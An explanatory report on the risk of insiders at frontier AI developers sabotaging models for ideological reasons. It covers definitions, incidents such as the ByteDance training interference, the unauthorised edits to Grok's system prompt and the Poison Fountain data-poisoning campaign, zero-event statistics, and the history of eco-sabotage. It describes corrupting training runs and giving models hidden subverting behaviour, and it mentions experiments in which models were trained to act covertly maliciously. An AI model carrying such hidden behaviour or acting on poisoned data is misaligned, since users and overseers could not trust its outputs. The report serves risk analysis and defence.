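# Ideologically Motivated Sabotage Risk Inside Frontier AI Developers

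## What counts as ideologically motivated sabotage by an insider?

Ideologically motivated sabotage is deliberate, unauthorised damage to an organisation's work, done mainly for a moral or political cause. An insider is someone with trusted access to the organisation, such as an employee or contractor. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their staff think the technology could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and some of their executives have said as much in public. The concern is legitimate and has serious arguments behind it, and people usually act on it through research, argument, political campaigning or changing jobs. A few security researchers ask whether it could also lead an employee to damage the work from inside. This is mostly conjecture so far, and as of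 April 2026 there was no documented case of an AI researcher committing or planning political violence.

People use "sabotage" loosely to describe leaks, strikes, and sometimes public criticism. The term needs a careful definition because an act that embarrasses a company calls for a very different response from one that corrupts its systems.

### Insider, sabotage, motive

*Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, suppliers, caretakers and former employees. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses an older, narrower definition, in which an insider is a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Martin and Mercer report that Britain's national authority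 on personnel security had a similar definition until 2023, when it switched to one much like CISA's. They note that the new wording makes everyone an insider. The broad definition is useful for AI developers because many employees have access and some of them are worried about what they are building, and it describes their position without accusing them. Martin and Mercer, like Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, also discuss insider risk from AI models, but the insiders considered here are people.

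CISA describes sabotage as deliberate action to harm an organisation's physical or virtual infrastructure. "Deliberate" excludes an engineer who deletes the wrong folder, which CISA classes as accident or negligence. Whether damage is unauthorised is harder to determine, because technical staff break things as part of the job. Michael Thomas, an IT operations manager at the software company ClickMotive, damaged its systems over one weekend and resigned, and the company spent more than $130,000 fixing the damage. He argued on appeal that his duties, which included deleting data and taking systems offline, gave him authority to damage the computers, so none of the damage was unauthorised. Costa (2017), writing for a federal appeals court in *United States of America v. Michael Thomas*, rejected the argument. An employee needs permission for the particular act of damage, and where the limits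 of a general power to impair a system are unclear, a court can look to the "expected norms of intended use".

At AI developers too, whether an act is sabotage can depend on whether colleagues have agreed to it or someone does it in secret. Engineers routinely halt training and discard failed models, and safety researchers even make models worse on purpose. Martin and Mercer mention experiments in which researchers trained language models to act in covertly malicious ways, to see whether later training would remove the behaviour.

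An ideological motive is a moral or political cause, as opposed to money, revenge or the orders of a foreign state. CISA attributes intentional insider threats to personal benefit or personal grievance. It includes political aims in its definitions of terrorism, which requires violence or the threat of it, and espionage, which is spying to obtain confidential information, but not in its definition of sabotage. An employee who secretly ruined a model for the sake of humanity would therefore meet CISA's definition of sabotage, although CISA does not connect that motive with sabotage. Pistillo and colleagues come closer to covering this case when they observe that insider risk exists even if the insider believes the act is "righteous or harmless".

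In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) include ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance among the motives of insiders who might attack AI models. They rate insiders as moderately likely to try, but this rating covers all three motives together, so it gives no estimate for ideology alone. They base the rating on reasoning about access and legal deterrence rather than a count of incidents.

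### What a developer has that can be harmed

Information security protects three properties. The *information security* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines confidentiality as keeping access and disclosure within authorised limits, integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability as timely and reliable access. For example, a hospital record loses confidentiality if a stranger reads it, integrity if someone changes the blood group, and availability if the system is down when the patient arrives. The three sometimes overlap, since a destroyed record is also unavailable.

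A frontier developer's most valuable possession is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Producing the weights requires training data (the text and other material the model learns from), the code that runs the training, and computing clusters (large halls of specialised chips that do the calculation). Developers also run safety tests to find out whether a model will deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. These tests are easy to overlook as an asset because they have no resale value, but they inform the decision to release the model. If somebody falsified the results, the developer would be wrong about how dangerous the model was.

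All of these can suffer each kind of harm, but defenders have not given each kind the same attention. Banerjee and Aarne think that market incentives protect availability, since an outage immediately costs revenue, and that work on the theft of weights has brought growing attention to confidentiality. They consider integrity neglected. Their technical reason is that programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, which a reviewer can read, whereas a model learns its behaviour from data. A corruption that enters through the data ends up in the model's weights, where a reviewer cannot simply read it.

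Sabotage differs from a leak because it damages integrity or availability. The computer-crime section of the U.S. Code draws the same line, defining damage as impairment to "the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system, or information". The omission of confidentiality appears deliberate, because the section's extortion clause mentions it separately.

### One employee, five acts

Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer becomes convinced that the company's next model will be dangerous. She considers resigning, reporting her concerns to a regulator, giving internal documents to a journalist, publishing the model weights, or corrupting a training run, the long computation that produces the weights.

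Resigning, even in public protest, is lawful and harms none of the three properties. When Jacob Coxon announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, nothing in the company's systems changed. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI and, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), said that the two companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety.

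An insider who reports a suspected wrong or danger to a regulator is whistleblowing, because she is telling someone who can act on it. Her report may be lawful even if it reveals company secrets. U.S. federal trade-secret law gives immunity to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If she is frightened by a project that breaks no law, this immunity may not cover her report, though other protections may apply.

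If she gives the documents to a journalist, she is leaking, which is an unauthorised disclosure that exposes the work without damaging it. The trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists. Her legal position would depend on what the documents contained, how she got them and what she had signed. Some people would still call her a whistleblower, and the public might well be grateful if the documents revealed a real danger. But the leak is not sabotage, because the training run continues as before.

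Publishing the weights is also a leak, and it is theft of intellectual property even though she helped create the model, because CISA's definition covers ideas and inventions that originated with the thief. The company keeps a working copy, so integrity and availability are intact, and a prosecutor would probably look to trade-secret law before the statute on computer damage. But this could have the gravest consequences of her five options, because nobody can recall published weights, and the people who download them may include those she would least want to have them. Sabotage is one kind of harm, and many acts of other kinds are worse than some acts of sabotage.

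An insider who corrupts a training run is clearly committing sabotage, because she acts deliberately, without her colleagues' agreement, and attacks the integrity of the model they are building. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish model sabotage, which makes the model less capable or less efficient, from model subversion, which gives it hidden behaviour that serves the attacker's own ends. Both would count as sabotage in the wider sense of unauthorised corruption of an organisation's work. Someone who only wanted to hold the technology back would presumably choose model sabotage, which Banerjee and Aarne consider relatively easy to detect because a weaker model does worse on ordinary performance tests.

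Under the computer-crime statute, a first offence of intentional damage can bring up to ten years in prison, for instance where losses reach $5,000 within a year. Liability depends on whether an insider meant to cause damage, so a noble motive is no defence. Banerjee and Aarne write that, as far as they know, no court has yet tested the law on an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access. The Thomas ruling suggests that broad access would not protect such an employee, but it is not binding in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

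An unhappy employee could also stay and work slowly, raising every objection she can find, asking for one more round of tests and letting deadlines pass. CISA's examples of sabotage include "noncompliance with maintenance or IT procedures", so an omission can qualify, and secretly slowing work in order to obstruct a project fits the definition of sabotage as obstruction. But delay alone proves very little. Tired people and careful people are slow too, and a safety tester who holds up a release may be doing her job. The computer-crime clause that covers insiders requires that the person transmit "a program, information, code, or command", and someone who merely does less work hasn't done that. An employee's contract may require her best efforts, as Thomas's employer expected of him, but a manager would normally deal with any failure to give them.

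Whether an employee acts openly probably settles most cases. If she tells her manager that she will not work on a project, she has refused, and the company can reassign or dismiss her. If she pretends to work on it while holding it back, she has deceived colleagues who rely on her, which is much closer to sabotage. This test is hard to apply because only she knows for certain whether she is holding the project back on purpose.

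### More than fear of extinction

Discussions of ideologically motivated sabotage tend to start with an employee who fears human extinction. Other convictions could lead to the same acts but put different things at risk.

Opposition to military use is an obvious motive. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now run on the US military's classified networks, and press accounts describe AI-embedded systems that pick out and rank targets in live operations. An employee who objects to that may not object to AI itself, and may be content for the same model to answer questions about tax. Labour politics is another motive, arising from lost livelihoods or the conditions of the people who work on the models. Those people are insiders too, so an account of ideological risk that looks only at well-paid researchers in San Francisco leaves out part of the workforce. Martin and Mercer note that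 the staff who fine-tune models for many technology companies tend to be poorly paid gig workers, whose ethical values are largely unknown.

Belief in open release, the view that powerful models should belong to everyone rather than to a handful of companies, contrasts most clearly with fear of extinction. An employee who holds this view has a reason to publish the weights but no reason to corrupt a training run. An employee who fears extinction would usually expect publication to make things worse. Asking whether "ideological" staff in general are a danger to a developer therefore means little, because both the type of threat and the asset at risk depend on the belief.

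An employee with partisan loyalties might try to slant a model's answers so that a system millions of people consult leans their party's way. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the least worrying form of subversion because a consistent political slant shows up in ordinary testing, although they concede that any judgement of what is neutral will be contested. National loyalty is harder to classify. A person who acts out of private patriotism is ideologically motivated, but may behave just like a spy taking orders from an intelligence service, and can become one. Martin and Mercer think that insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside group could cause the most harm.

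Another motive is the belief that AI systems have moral standing, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. An employee who was sure of this might see deleting a model as killing, and some safety tests as cruelty. They might want to protect the model from the company, which is nearly the opposite of what someone afraid of the model would want.

### Conviction, moral injury and grievance

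Two employees can share a belief and still have different motives. Ideological conviction is the judgement that a technology, or a particular use of it, is wrong and ought to stop. A person can hold it without ever having worked in AI. Moral injury is distress at having taken part in something one judges gravely wrong. An outside critic may hold the same opinions as a researcher who helped build a model and now thinks it a menace, but does not share that distress. A personal grievance concerns what the employer has done to the employee, such as a refused promotion, an insult or a dismissal.

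One way to distinguish grievance, ideological conviction and moral injury is to ask what would relieve each. An apology and a promotion might end a grievance, but they wouldn't help someone who believes the project endangers everybody. Nor would a rival company taking over the project. Moral injury may ease when the person leaves or makes some kind of amends, even if the project continues.

In real people these motives overlap, as Costa's account of the Thomas case shows. Thomas was upset that the company had fired a friend in his department, and the smaller team also meant more work for him. He told the FBI that he was "frustrated" with the company and wanted to make the job harder for whoever replaced him. Under CISA's categories this would be a grievance, which is surely the best single word for it. But a good deal of labour politics also begins with loyalty to a dismissed colleague, and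 if Thomas had written a manifesto about how the company treated its staff, the same acts might have been classified as ideological.

The explanations people give afterwards are limited evidence of their motives. Martin and Mercer remark, of human reasoning in general, that someone who has to account for a decision may offer a rational-sounding explanation that isn't necessarily the real one. An offender has reason to claim a cause because it sounds better than a grudge, while an employer has reason to prefer the grudge because a disgruntled employee raises fewer questions about the product than a frightened expert does. The definition requires an act done "mainly" for a cause, which amounts to requiring that the person would not have done it otherwise. Investigators can't rerun the events to test this, so any count of ideological cases includes some guesswork about motives.

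## Has it happened at an AI developer?

As of April 2026, there was no documented case of a disillusioned AI researcher carrying out or plotting political violence, and none appears to have come to light since. Concern about such people therefore rests on analogy with other industries and movements. But political violence is a much narrower category than sabotage. A search for violent researchers would miss an employee who secretly ruined a training run without physically hurting anyone.

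Several times, AI developers have accused their own staff of interfering with systems or trying to collect secrets. None of these incidents is a clear case of ideologically motivated sabotage, although some come fairly close. In most of them, motive is hard to judge because the main source is the company, which has its own reasons for preferring one explanation to another.

### The ByteDance intern

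The clearest allegation of sabotage has no apparent connection to fears about AI. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, announced that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for maliciously interfering with model training on a research project. The intern worked on one of its commercial technology teams, so he had a legitimate reason to use the company's systems. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its products or its main language models, and that rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. It later sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. He reportedly denied responsibility, and no outlet appears to have reported a judgment.

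Chinese press reports attributed the interference to resentment over how the team divided its resources. That would make the motive a personal grievance, much like Michael Thomas's at ClickMotive. The case is still relevant to ideological sabotage because, if ByteDance's account is right, an intern had enough access to disrupt his colleagues' research, and an intern with a moral objection to the project could have done the same.

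### Two unauthorised changes to Grok

Both incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, involved the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. A system prompt is the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's question. Anyone who edits it can change what the chatbot tells millions of people without changing the model weights, and far more quickly than by retraining the model.

In February 2025 users found instructions for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help. The company reversed it. On this account the employee acted deliberately, and the edit made Grok's answers less reliable, but the employee was trying to improve the product, so the incident is closer to poor judgement than to sabotage.

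The second change, in May 2025, is harder to dismiss. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had broken company policy by altering the prompt to direct a particular response on a political topic, and had bypassed the normal review to do it. The company did not publicly identify the person or give a motive.

Of the known incidents at AI developers, this one probably comes closest to ideologically motivated sabotage. Someone with access corrupted the behaviour of a working system, apparently for a political purpose. But the purpose is inferred from what Grok wrote, and a prank or a clumsy experiment could have produced the same text. It is also uncertain whether the change was fully unauthorised, since outsiders have only xAI's word for it. Musk had publicly made similar claims about white South Africans, and some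 observers doubted that a rogue employee was to blame. If a senior person had approved the edit, it would have been company policy and not sabotage.

Neither change had anything to do with slowing AI down. Users noticed both quickly and complained in public, as Banerjee and Aarne would expect of a political slant. An employee who wanted to hold back a model's development would have no reason to choose something so visible.

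### The recording device at OpenAI

The criminal case against a former OpenAI engineer concerns secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Abdulrahman Alfozan had worked for the company since July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco and concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government. Prosecutors say security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or join its meetings. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

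OpenAI dismissed him and told the press that it had evidence he planned to place more devices around the building. It also said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, Associated Press). The criminal complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

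Officials nevertheless treated the arrest as a matter of national security from the start. Attorney General Todd Blanche described the case as an alleged attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications, and the director of national intelligence linked it to the global race for advanced AI. Prosecutors later told the court that Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. They also said that, when he was arrested, he was planning to fly to Riyadh three days later with his wife and son, on one-way tickets booked by the Saudi government. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount.

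These allegations are suggestive, but the charge is much narrower. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Alfozan had pleaded not guilty to a single count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and that prosecutors had not charged him with espionage. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, set a trial date of 20 January 2027 and expressed concern that the defence was not receiving all the evidence it should. On 24 November a magistrate judge, Alex Tse, who had earlier considered Alfozan a flight risk, granted him release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

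Neither the act nor the motive has therefore been proved. If a foreign government directed the recording, the case would not count as ideologically motivated. No public evidence suggests that Alfozan objected to OpenAI's work or wanted to stop it. Even if a jury convicts him, the recording would not be sabotage, because a hidden microphone does not alter the company's models or computers.

The case shows how quickly people can settle on a motive. For about six weeks, the public account was that a foreign spy had been inside a leading AI company. Then a judge who had seen the government's evidence on bail said it did not support that account. If an employee known for worrying about AI had been accused of the same act, commentators might have been just as quick to call it ideological.

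### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a campaign that appeared in January 2026, has the clearest ideological motive of any incident involving people who may be AI company staff. Its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they want to damage it. They ask website owners to feed bad data to the crawlers that AI companies use to collect training text from the web. The organisers are anonymous but say they work for large US AI companies.

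If that is true, some employees of AI companies are trying to harm the technology for the sake of humanity, which is what the security researchers had in mind. But nobody has publicly verified the claim. Anonymous activists have a reason to claim to be insiders, since a warning from people who build AI attracts more attention than one from outsiders.

Even if the organisers are who they say they are, their jobs have little to do with how the campaign works, because it relies on website owners and anyone with a website can take part. An employee who joined from home would not be using a password or office pass from her employer. She would still count as an insider under CISA's broad definition, and she might be drawing on knowledge of how her company gathers its data. But she would hardly be exploiting the trust that makes insiders dangerous and that security departments try to manage.

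Whether the campaign amounts to sabotage is also debatable. Its organisers openly aim to corrupt models. But website owners are generally free to decide what they publish, and many never agreed to let AI companies collect their pages. Some people would see serving nonsense to a crawler as self-defence. The campaign's effect is unknown. Research on data poisoning makes it somewhat plausible that Poison Fountain could damage a model, but no developer appears to have reported that it has.

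### Attacks by outsiders

The violence connected with AI so far has come from people with no known position inside a developer. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses, and told security guards he wanted to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. He had written online that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

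The attack appears to be ideological, of the kind that people fear from an alarmed researcher. But at a hearing covered in ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the defence said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that he has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, which is treatment in place of prosecution, but his public defender said that the defence was not seeking it for now. The two explanations can both be true, since a person in a psychotic state may take up a fear that many healthy people share and act on it in a way that they would not.

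Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and faces federal and local charges. In July 2026 a California judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. Police had also searched for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had telephoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and she may not have known what he was planning.

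Two days after the firebomb, police arrested two people over a shot allegedly fired towards the same house. The suspected offence was negligent discharge of a gun, which does not require an intention to hit the house or a political aim, so it is probably too early to count the incident as an attack on an AI leader.

After midnight on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre project in his district less than a week earlier. They left a note under the doormat that read "No Data Centers". The note suggests a political motive, but not necessarily a belief that AI will cause a catastrophe, since residents had been protesting about the project's effects on the environment and the neighbourhood.

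In an earlier scare, in November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a warning about a co-founder of Stop AI, a protest group that had blockaded the company's doors as part of a campaign of non-violent civil disobedience. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member and that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The group alerted the police. He then disappeared, and no attack appears to have followed. The evidence of danger was his former colleagues' concern about what he might do, and they had good reason to be cautious.

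Some accounts of AI-related violence also include the Zizians, a small group from the fringes of the Californian rationalist community. Authorities have linked the group to several killings. The dead included a landlord and a border patrol agent but nobody known for building AI, so it is doubtful how far AI motivated the violence.

The attackers who lacked access targeted people and homes, which they could find from outside. None of this violence is known to have delayed a model. An insider who wanted to stop a project would need violence less, because she could reach the project itself. Attacks by outsiders are therefore weak evidence of what alarmed employees would do, but they show that fear of AI, perhaps combined with illness, can accompany serious violence.

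### The cases side by side

| Case | Insider or outsider | Motive, as far as known | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Insider | Reportedly a grievance over resources | Alleged sabotage |
| Grok prompt, February 2025 | Insider, according to xAI | Reportedly meant to help | Unauthorised change, doubtful as sabotage |
| Grok prompt, May 2025 | Insider, according to xAI | Unknown, with political content | Probably sabotage, if unauthorised |
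| Stop AI co-founder, November 2025 | Outsider | Opposition to AI | Feared violence, no known attack |
| Poison Fountain, January 2026 | Claimed insiders, using no inside access | Fear of machine intelligence | Attempted sabotage, in a loose sense |
| Shots at councillor's home, April 2026 | Unknown attacker, presumably an outsider | Apparently opposition to data centres | Violence |
| Firebomb at Altman's home, April 2026 | Outsider | Fear of extinction, with psychosis according to the defence | Alleged violence |
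| OpenAI recording device, autumn 2026 | Insider | Unproved | Alleged eavesdropping, closest to a leak |

No established case at an AI developer combines inside access, a political cause and damage to the work. The May 2025 change to Grok may combine all three, but its motive is a guess. The reported motive in the ByteDance case was not political, and the Poison Fountain campaign did not involve inside access.

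### What a record of zero can show

A count of zero cases is more reassuring the more people have had the opportunity to commit sabotage. Statisticians measure this opportunity in person-years, where one person employed for one year contributes one. Suppose that each employee has the same small chance *r* of committing sabotage in any year, independently of the others. Over *N* person-years, the expected number of cases is *rN*, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−*rN*).

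The usual upper limit on *r* is the rate at which a clean record would have a 5% probability. That probability is e^(−*rN*), which equals 0.05 when *rN* is almost exactly 3, so the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/*N*.

Nobody has published a good count of person-years at frontier AI developers, but an illustrative figure is 30,000, or 10,000 people employed for three years. The upper bound is then 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000 per person per year, which would mean about one case a year among 10,000 staff. A rate of one case every three years would also be consistent with the record, since an industry with that rate would have no cases in a three-year period 37% of the time.

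The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far below it. A record of zero cases is most likely if the true rate is zero. The record does make rates as high as 1 in 1,000 employees per year very unlikely, because 30,000 person-years would then produce about 30 cases, and the chance of seeing none would be negligible. If AI companies do employ many would-be saboteurs, then either few of them have acted or nobody has noticed.

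Counting only the employees who are deeply alarmed about AI raises the upper bound on sabotage for each person but not for the industry. If 5% of the 10,000 employees are deeply alarmed, those 500 people account for 1,500 person-years over three years. The upper bound for each of them rises to 1 in 500 a year, which across 500 people is still one case a year. The narrower count mostly makes each alarmed employee look more dangerous without any new evidence, which is unfair to them and doesn't help a security department.

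All of this assumes that every case becomes public. That is reasonable for violence, because the police respond to a firebombing, although an abandoned plan may leave no trace. It is much less reasonable for sabotage. Someone first has to notice that a model or test result is wrong. Investigators then have to establish that a person caused the fault on purpose, which is hard because training runs often fail for innocent reasons. Finally, the company has to disclose what happened, and it may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly and avoid alarming its customers.

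If only a fraction *p* of cases becomes public, the upper bound rises to 3/(*pN*). Suppose, for illustration, that half of all cases are noticed, half of those are proved, and half of those are disclosed. Then one in eight becomes public, and the upper bound for 10,000 staff rises from one case a year to eight. No one knows the real value of *p*, but the known incidents suggest that it is well below 1 for sabotage, because several came to light for reasons that would not apply to a more discreet act. ByteDance made its announcement two months after the dismissal, when rumours were already spreading online. The changes to Grok came to light because its answers are public. Outsiders would not see a corrupted experiment on an unreleased model.

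Some of the remaining ideological cases are not counted because their motive is unclear. An employer that catches a saboteur may never learn why he did it, or may record a grievance because that is the simplest explanation. Reclassifying the doubtful cases affects the numbers less than secrecy does. If the May 2025 change to Grok counts as one ideological case, the equivalent upper bound becomes about 4.7/*N*, or roughly 1.6 cases a year among 10,000 staff.

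The assumption of a constant rate may be the least safe. AI developers have grown quickly and their models have become far more capable, so a person-year from 2023 may be weak evidence of how an employee would behave in 2027. People also might not act independently. A single event, such as a release that many staff consider reckless, could push several of them towards drastic action at once, producing a cluster of cases after years with none.

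## What did radical environmental and anti-technology movements do?

AI developers have a short history of sabotage, so most of the evidence about sabotage for a moral cause comes from attacks on other targets, such as logging machinery, animal laboratories, power lines and occasionally scientists. Many of the attackers believed that an industry was doing irreversible harm and that governments would not stop it, which is roughly what some alarmed AI researchers believe. Almost all of them attacked from outside, so their history is better evidence of how far people with such beliefs have been willing to go than of what an employee would do.

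### Earth First! and monkeywrenching

Earth First! began in the United States in 1980. Its most prominent founder, Dave Foreman, had been a lobbyist for the Wilderness Society, a mainstream conservation group. Members openly blockaded logging roads, and some also secretly disabled equipment. They called the sabotage "monkeywrenching", after Edward Abbey's 1975 novel *The Monkey Wrench Gang*, in which four friends sabotage development in the American desert. Foreman told saboteurs never to harm people or other living things.

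Bron Taylor, a scholar of religion who did long fieldwork among radical environmental activists, examined their conduct over the movement's first 18 years in *Religion, Violence and Radical Environmentalism* (1998). Taylor describes a new religious movement whose members held nature sacred and expected ecosystems to collapse, and human societies with them. They talked constantly of war, and one publication printed the line that the people killing the earth "have names and addresses". Yet Taylor found little evidence that activists intended to maim or kill anyone.

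Taylor found few exceptions, and most were unplanned. In 1990 an activist named Lee Dessaux attacked two bison hunters with a ski pole after watching them shoot a mother bison in front of her calf. Dessaux told Taylor that he had lost his temper, and that it was laughable to call the movement terrorist. He asked, "don't you think we'd have killed people by now?" In 1992 the owner of a North Carolina wood-chip mill woke to find it on fire and shot at a fleeing figure. The figure shot back, knocking him down but not seriously injuring him. Taylor knew of no other case in which a radical environmentalist had used a gun.

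Some of the sabotage was dangerous even if the activists did not intend to hurt anyone. From about 1982 they practised tree spiking, which made logs hazardous to saw and was meant to deter companies from cutting the trees. Taylor argued that spiking should not hurt mill workers if the owner installed safety barriers and enforced the rules. But this left workers to bear the risk and made their safety depend on employers the activists regarded as reckless. In 1987 a saw at a Californian mill hit a spike and broke, nearly killing a young worker named George Alexander. Nobody has shown that Earth First! put the spike there, but by then the tactic was closely associated with the group.

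In 1989 the FBI arrested Foreman and four others over plans to sabotage power lines serving nuclear plants and water projects in Arizona. Officials called the plot the country's first act of environmental terrorism. Taylor expected that continued attacks on power lines would eventually injure someone, probably because the saboteurs did not foresee the consequences.

### The Animal and Earth Liberation Fronts

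The Animal Liberation Front (ALF) started in Britain in the 1970s, and the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) started in 1992 as an anarchist offshoot of Earth First!'s English branch. Both used arson far more than Earth First! did. In October 1996 arsonists burned down a US Forest Service ranger station in Oregon, apparently in the ELF's name, and two years later the ELF did $12 million of damage to a ski resort at Vail, Colorado. According to Taylor, most Earth First! activists thought such arson was immoral or counterproductive.

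Neither front had a headquarters or members in the ordinary sense. People formed small groups, chose their own targets and claimed their actions under the shared name, a structure researchers call leaderless resistance. *Leaderless Resistance and Ideological Inclusion* (Joosse, 2007) argues that this structure made groups hard for the police to infiltrate and also helped the ELF avoid the kind of quarrels over doctrine on which Earth First! had wasted effort. The ELF dropped every belief beyond the need to stop the destruction of nature, so an anarchist and a wilderness romantic could both act in its name without settling their differences, and more people took action as a result. But without a leader, nobody could check whether a group had its facts right before it struck.

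Chermak, Freilich and colleagues (2013) give the most detailed figures in *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks by Environmental and Animal Rights Extremists*. They looked for every known arson and bombing by the ELF or ALF in the United States from 1995 to 2010 and found 239, 55% by the ELF and 45% by the ALF. They classed 62% as bombings, but they counted any fire started with an incendiary device as a bombing. Few of the attacks involved explosives in the usual sense, and none killed anyone.

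The ELF and the ALF chose different targets. About 41% of the ELF's attacks hit private homes, typically new houses on development sites, and another 24% hit car and truck dealerships. The ALF mostly attacked meat and food plants, universities, and fur and leather companies.

A small number of people carried out many of the attacks. Chermak and colleagues identified 59 convicted offenders and linked them to 147 offences, counting each person's part in a shared attack separately. Seven of them account for 65 of those offences (44%), and one was linked to 15. One group, known as "the Family", carried out more than 20 of the 239 attacks. The number of attacks rose from 9 in 2002 to 28 in 2003, then fell to a low level after 2005. Chermak and colleagues suggest that these swings may reflect individual cells starting up and getting caught. A rise in attacks therefore need not mean that more people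 had been persuaded to commit sabotage.

Few offenders had been visible as activists. Only 6% had attended the movement's protests and 2% had handed out leaflets. Half had joined a group through somebody they knew. In these figures, Chermak and colleagues counted each person once per offence, so the most prolific offenders weigh most heavily. They also relied on press and court records, which often omit a quiet person's past. The police made an arrest in only about a third of the attacks, and the people they never caught may have been different. Even so, anyone watching the protests for future arsonists would probably have missed most of them.

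### Theodore Kaczynski

While Earth First! was debating whether to damage bulldozers, Theodore Kaczynski was mailing bombs to people, including scientists and business executives. Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who lived alone in a cabin in Montana, killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. The FBI called him the Unabomber. In September 1995 *The Washington Post* published his 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, after he threatened to continue bombing. The police arrested him the following April.

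Politicians and journalists soon labelled Kaczynski an environmental terrorist. Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, tested the label against his journals, drafts and letters, including papers the FBI had taken from his cabin. Kaczynski first heard of Earth First! in about 1987, nearly a decade after he began bombing. He read its journal and apparently used a related tabloid to choose some of his victims, but he took most of his ideas from elsewhere, chiefly from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and from popular works on biology and psychology.

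His central claim was that people need goals that take real effort to reach, and that they evolved to meet this need by struggling for food and shelter. He argued that industrial society has made survival easy and offers hobbies and careers as substitutes, which leaves people frustrated and powerless. In his view, technology also requires people to suppress their instincts so that large organisations can function. He therefore wanted to destroy the whole technological system, and he regarded damage to forests as a side issue.

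Fleming distinguishes Kaczynski from environmentalists by asking what could have changed his mind. An environmentalist who opposes modern technology might accept it if it stopped climate change and saved the remaining wilderness. Kaczynski conceded that rational planning might someday solve environmental problems, but he still wanted the technological system gone. The same question would distinguish him from most worried AI researchers, who would presumably welcome a powerful model they knew was safe.

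Fleming also offers Kaczynski's view of nature as an explanation for the killing. Radical environmentalists tended to see nature as a cooperative community in which all life is sacred, which made murder hard to justify. Kaczynski saw it as a violent struggle for survival in which killing was natural. This contrast fits the evidence, but it can be at most part of the explanation, because many people see nature as a struggle and never hurt anyone. In a 1971 journal entry, Kaczynski wrote that his motive was "simply personal revenge", but also that he hated what was happening to freedom. Fleming thinks ideology explains Kaczynski's choice of victims, though psychology may explain his turn to violence. Personal grudges alone would have given him little reason to bomb scientists he had never met.

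### From Mexico to Berlin

Individualistas Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (ITS, "Individualists Tending toward the Wild") appeared in Mexico in 2011 and sent mail bombs to nanotechnology researchers. One bomb injured two professors at a university campus near Mexico City that August. The group had clearly learned from Kaczynski, but he repudiated it in 2012, and it later gave up hope of changing society. By 2016, according to HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, it treated violence as an end in itself and denied that anyone was innocent.

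ITS has claimed several murders, but its claims are unreliable. HSToday calls its claims about killings in the United States false. In Mexico, the group said it had killed a student, but a court convicted the student's boyfriend. A group that wants to be feared benefits from claiming other people's crimes, so a claim of responsibility is only a starting point for working out who committed a crime and why.

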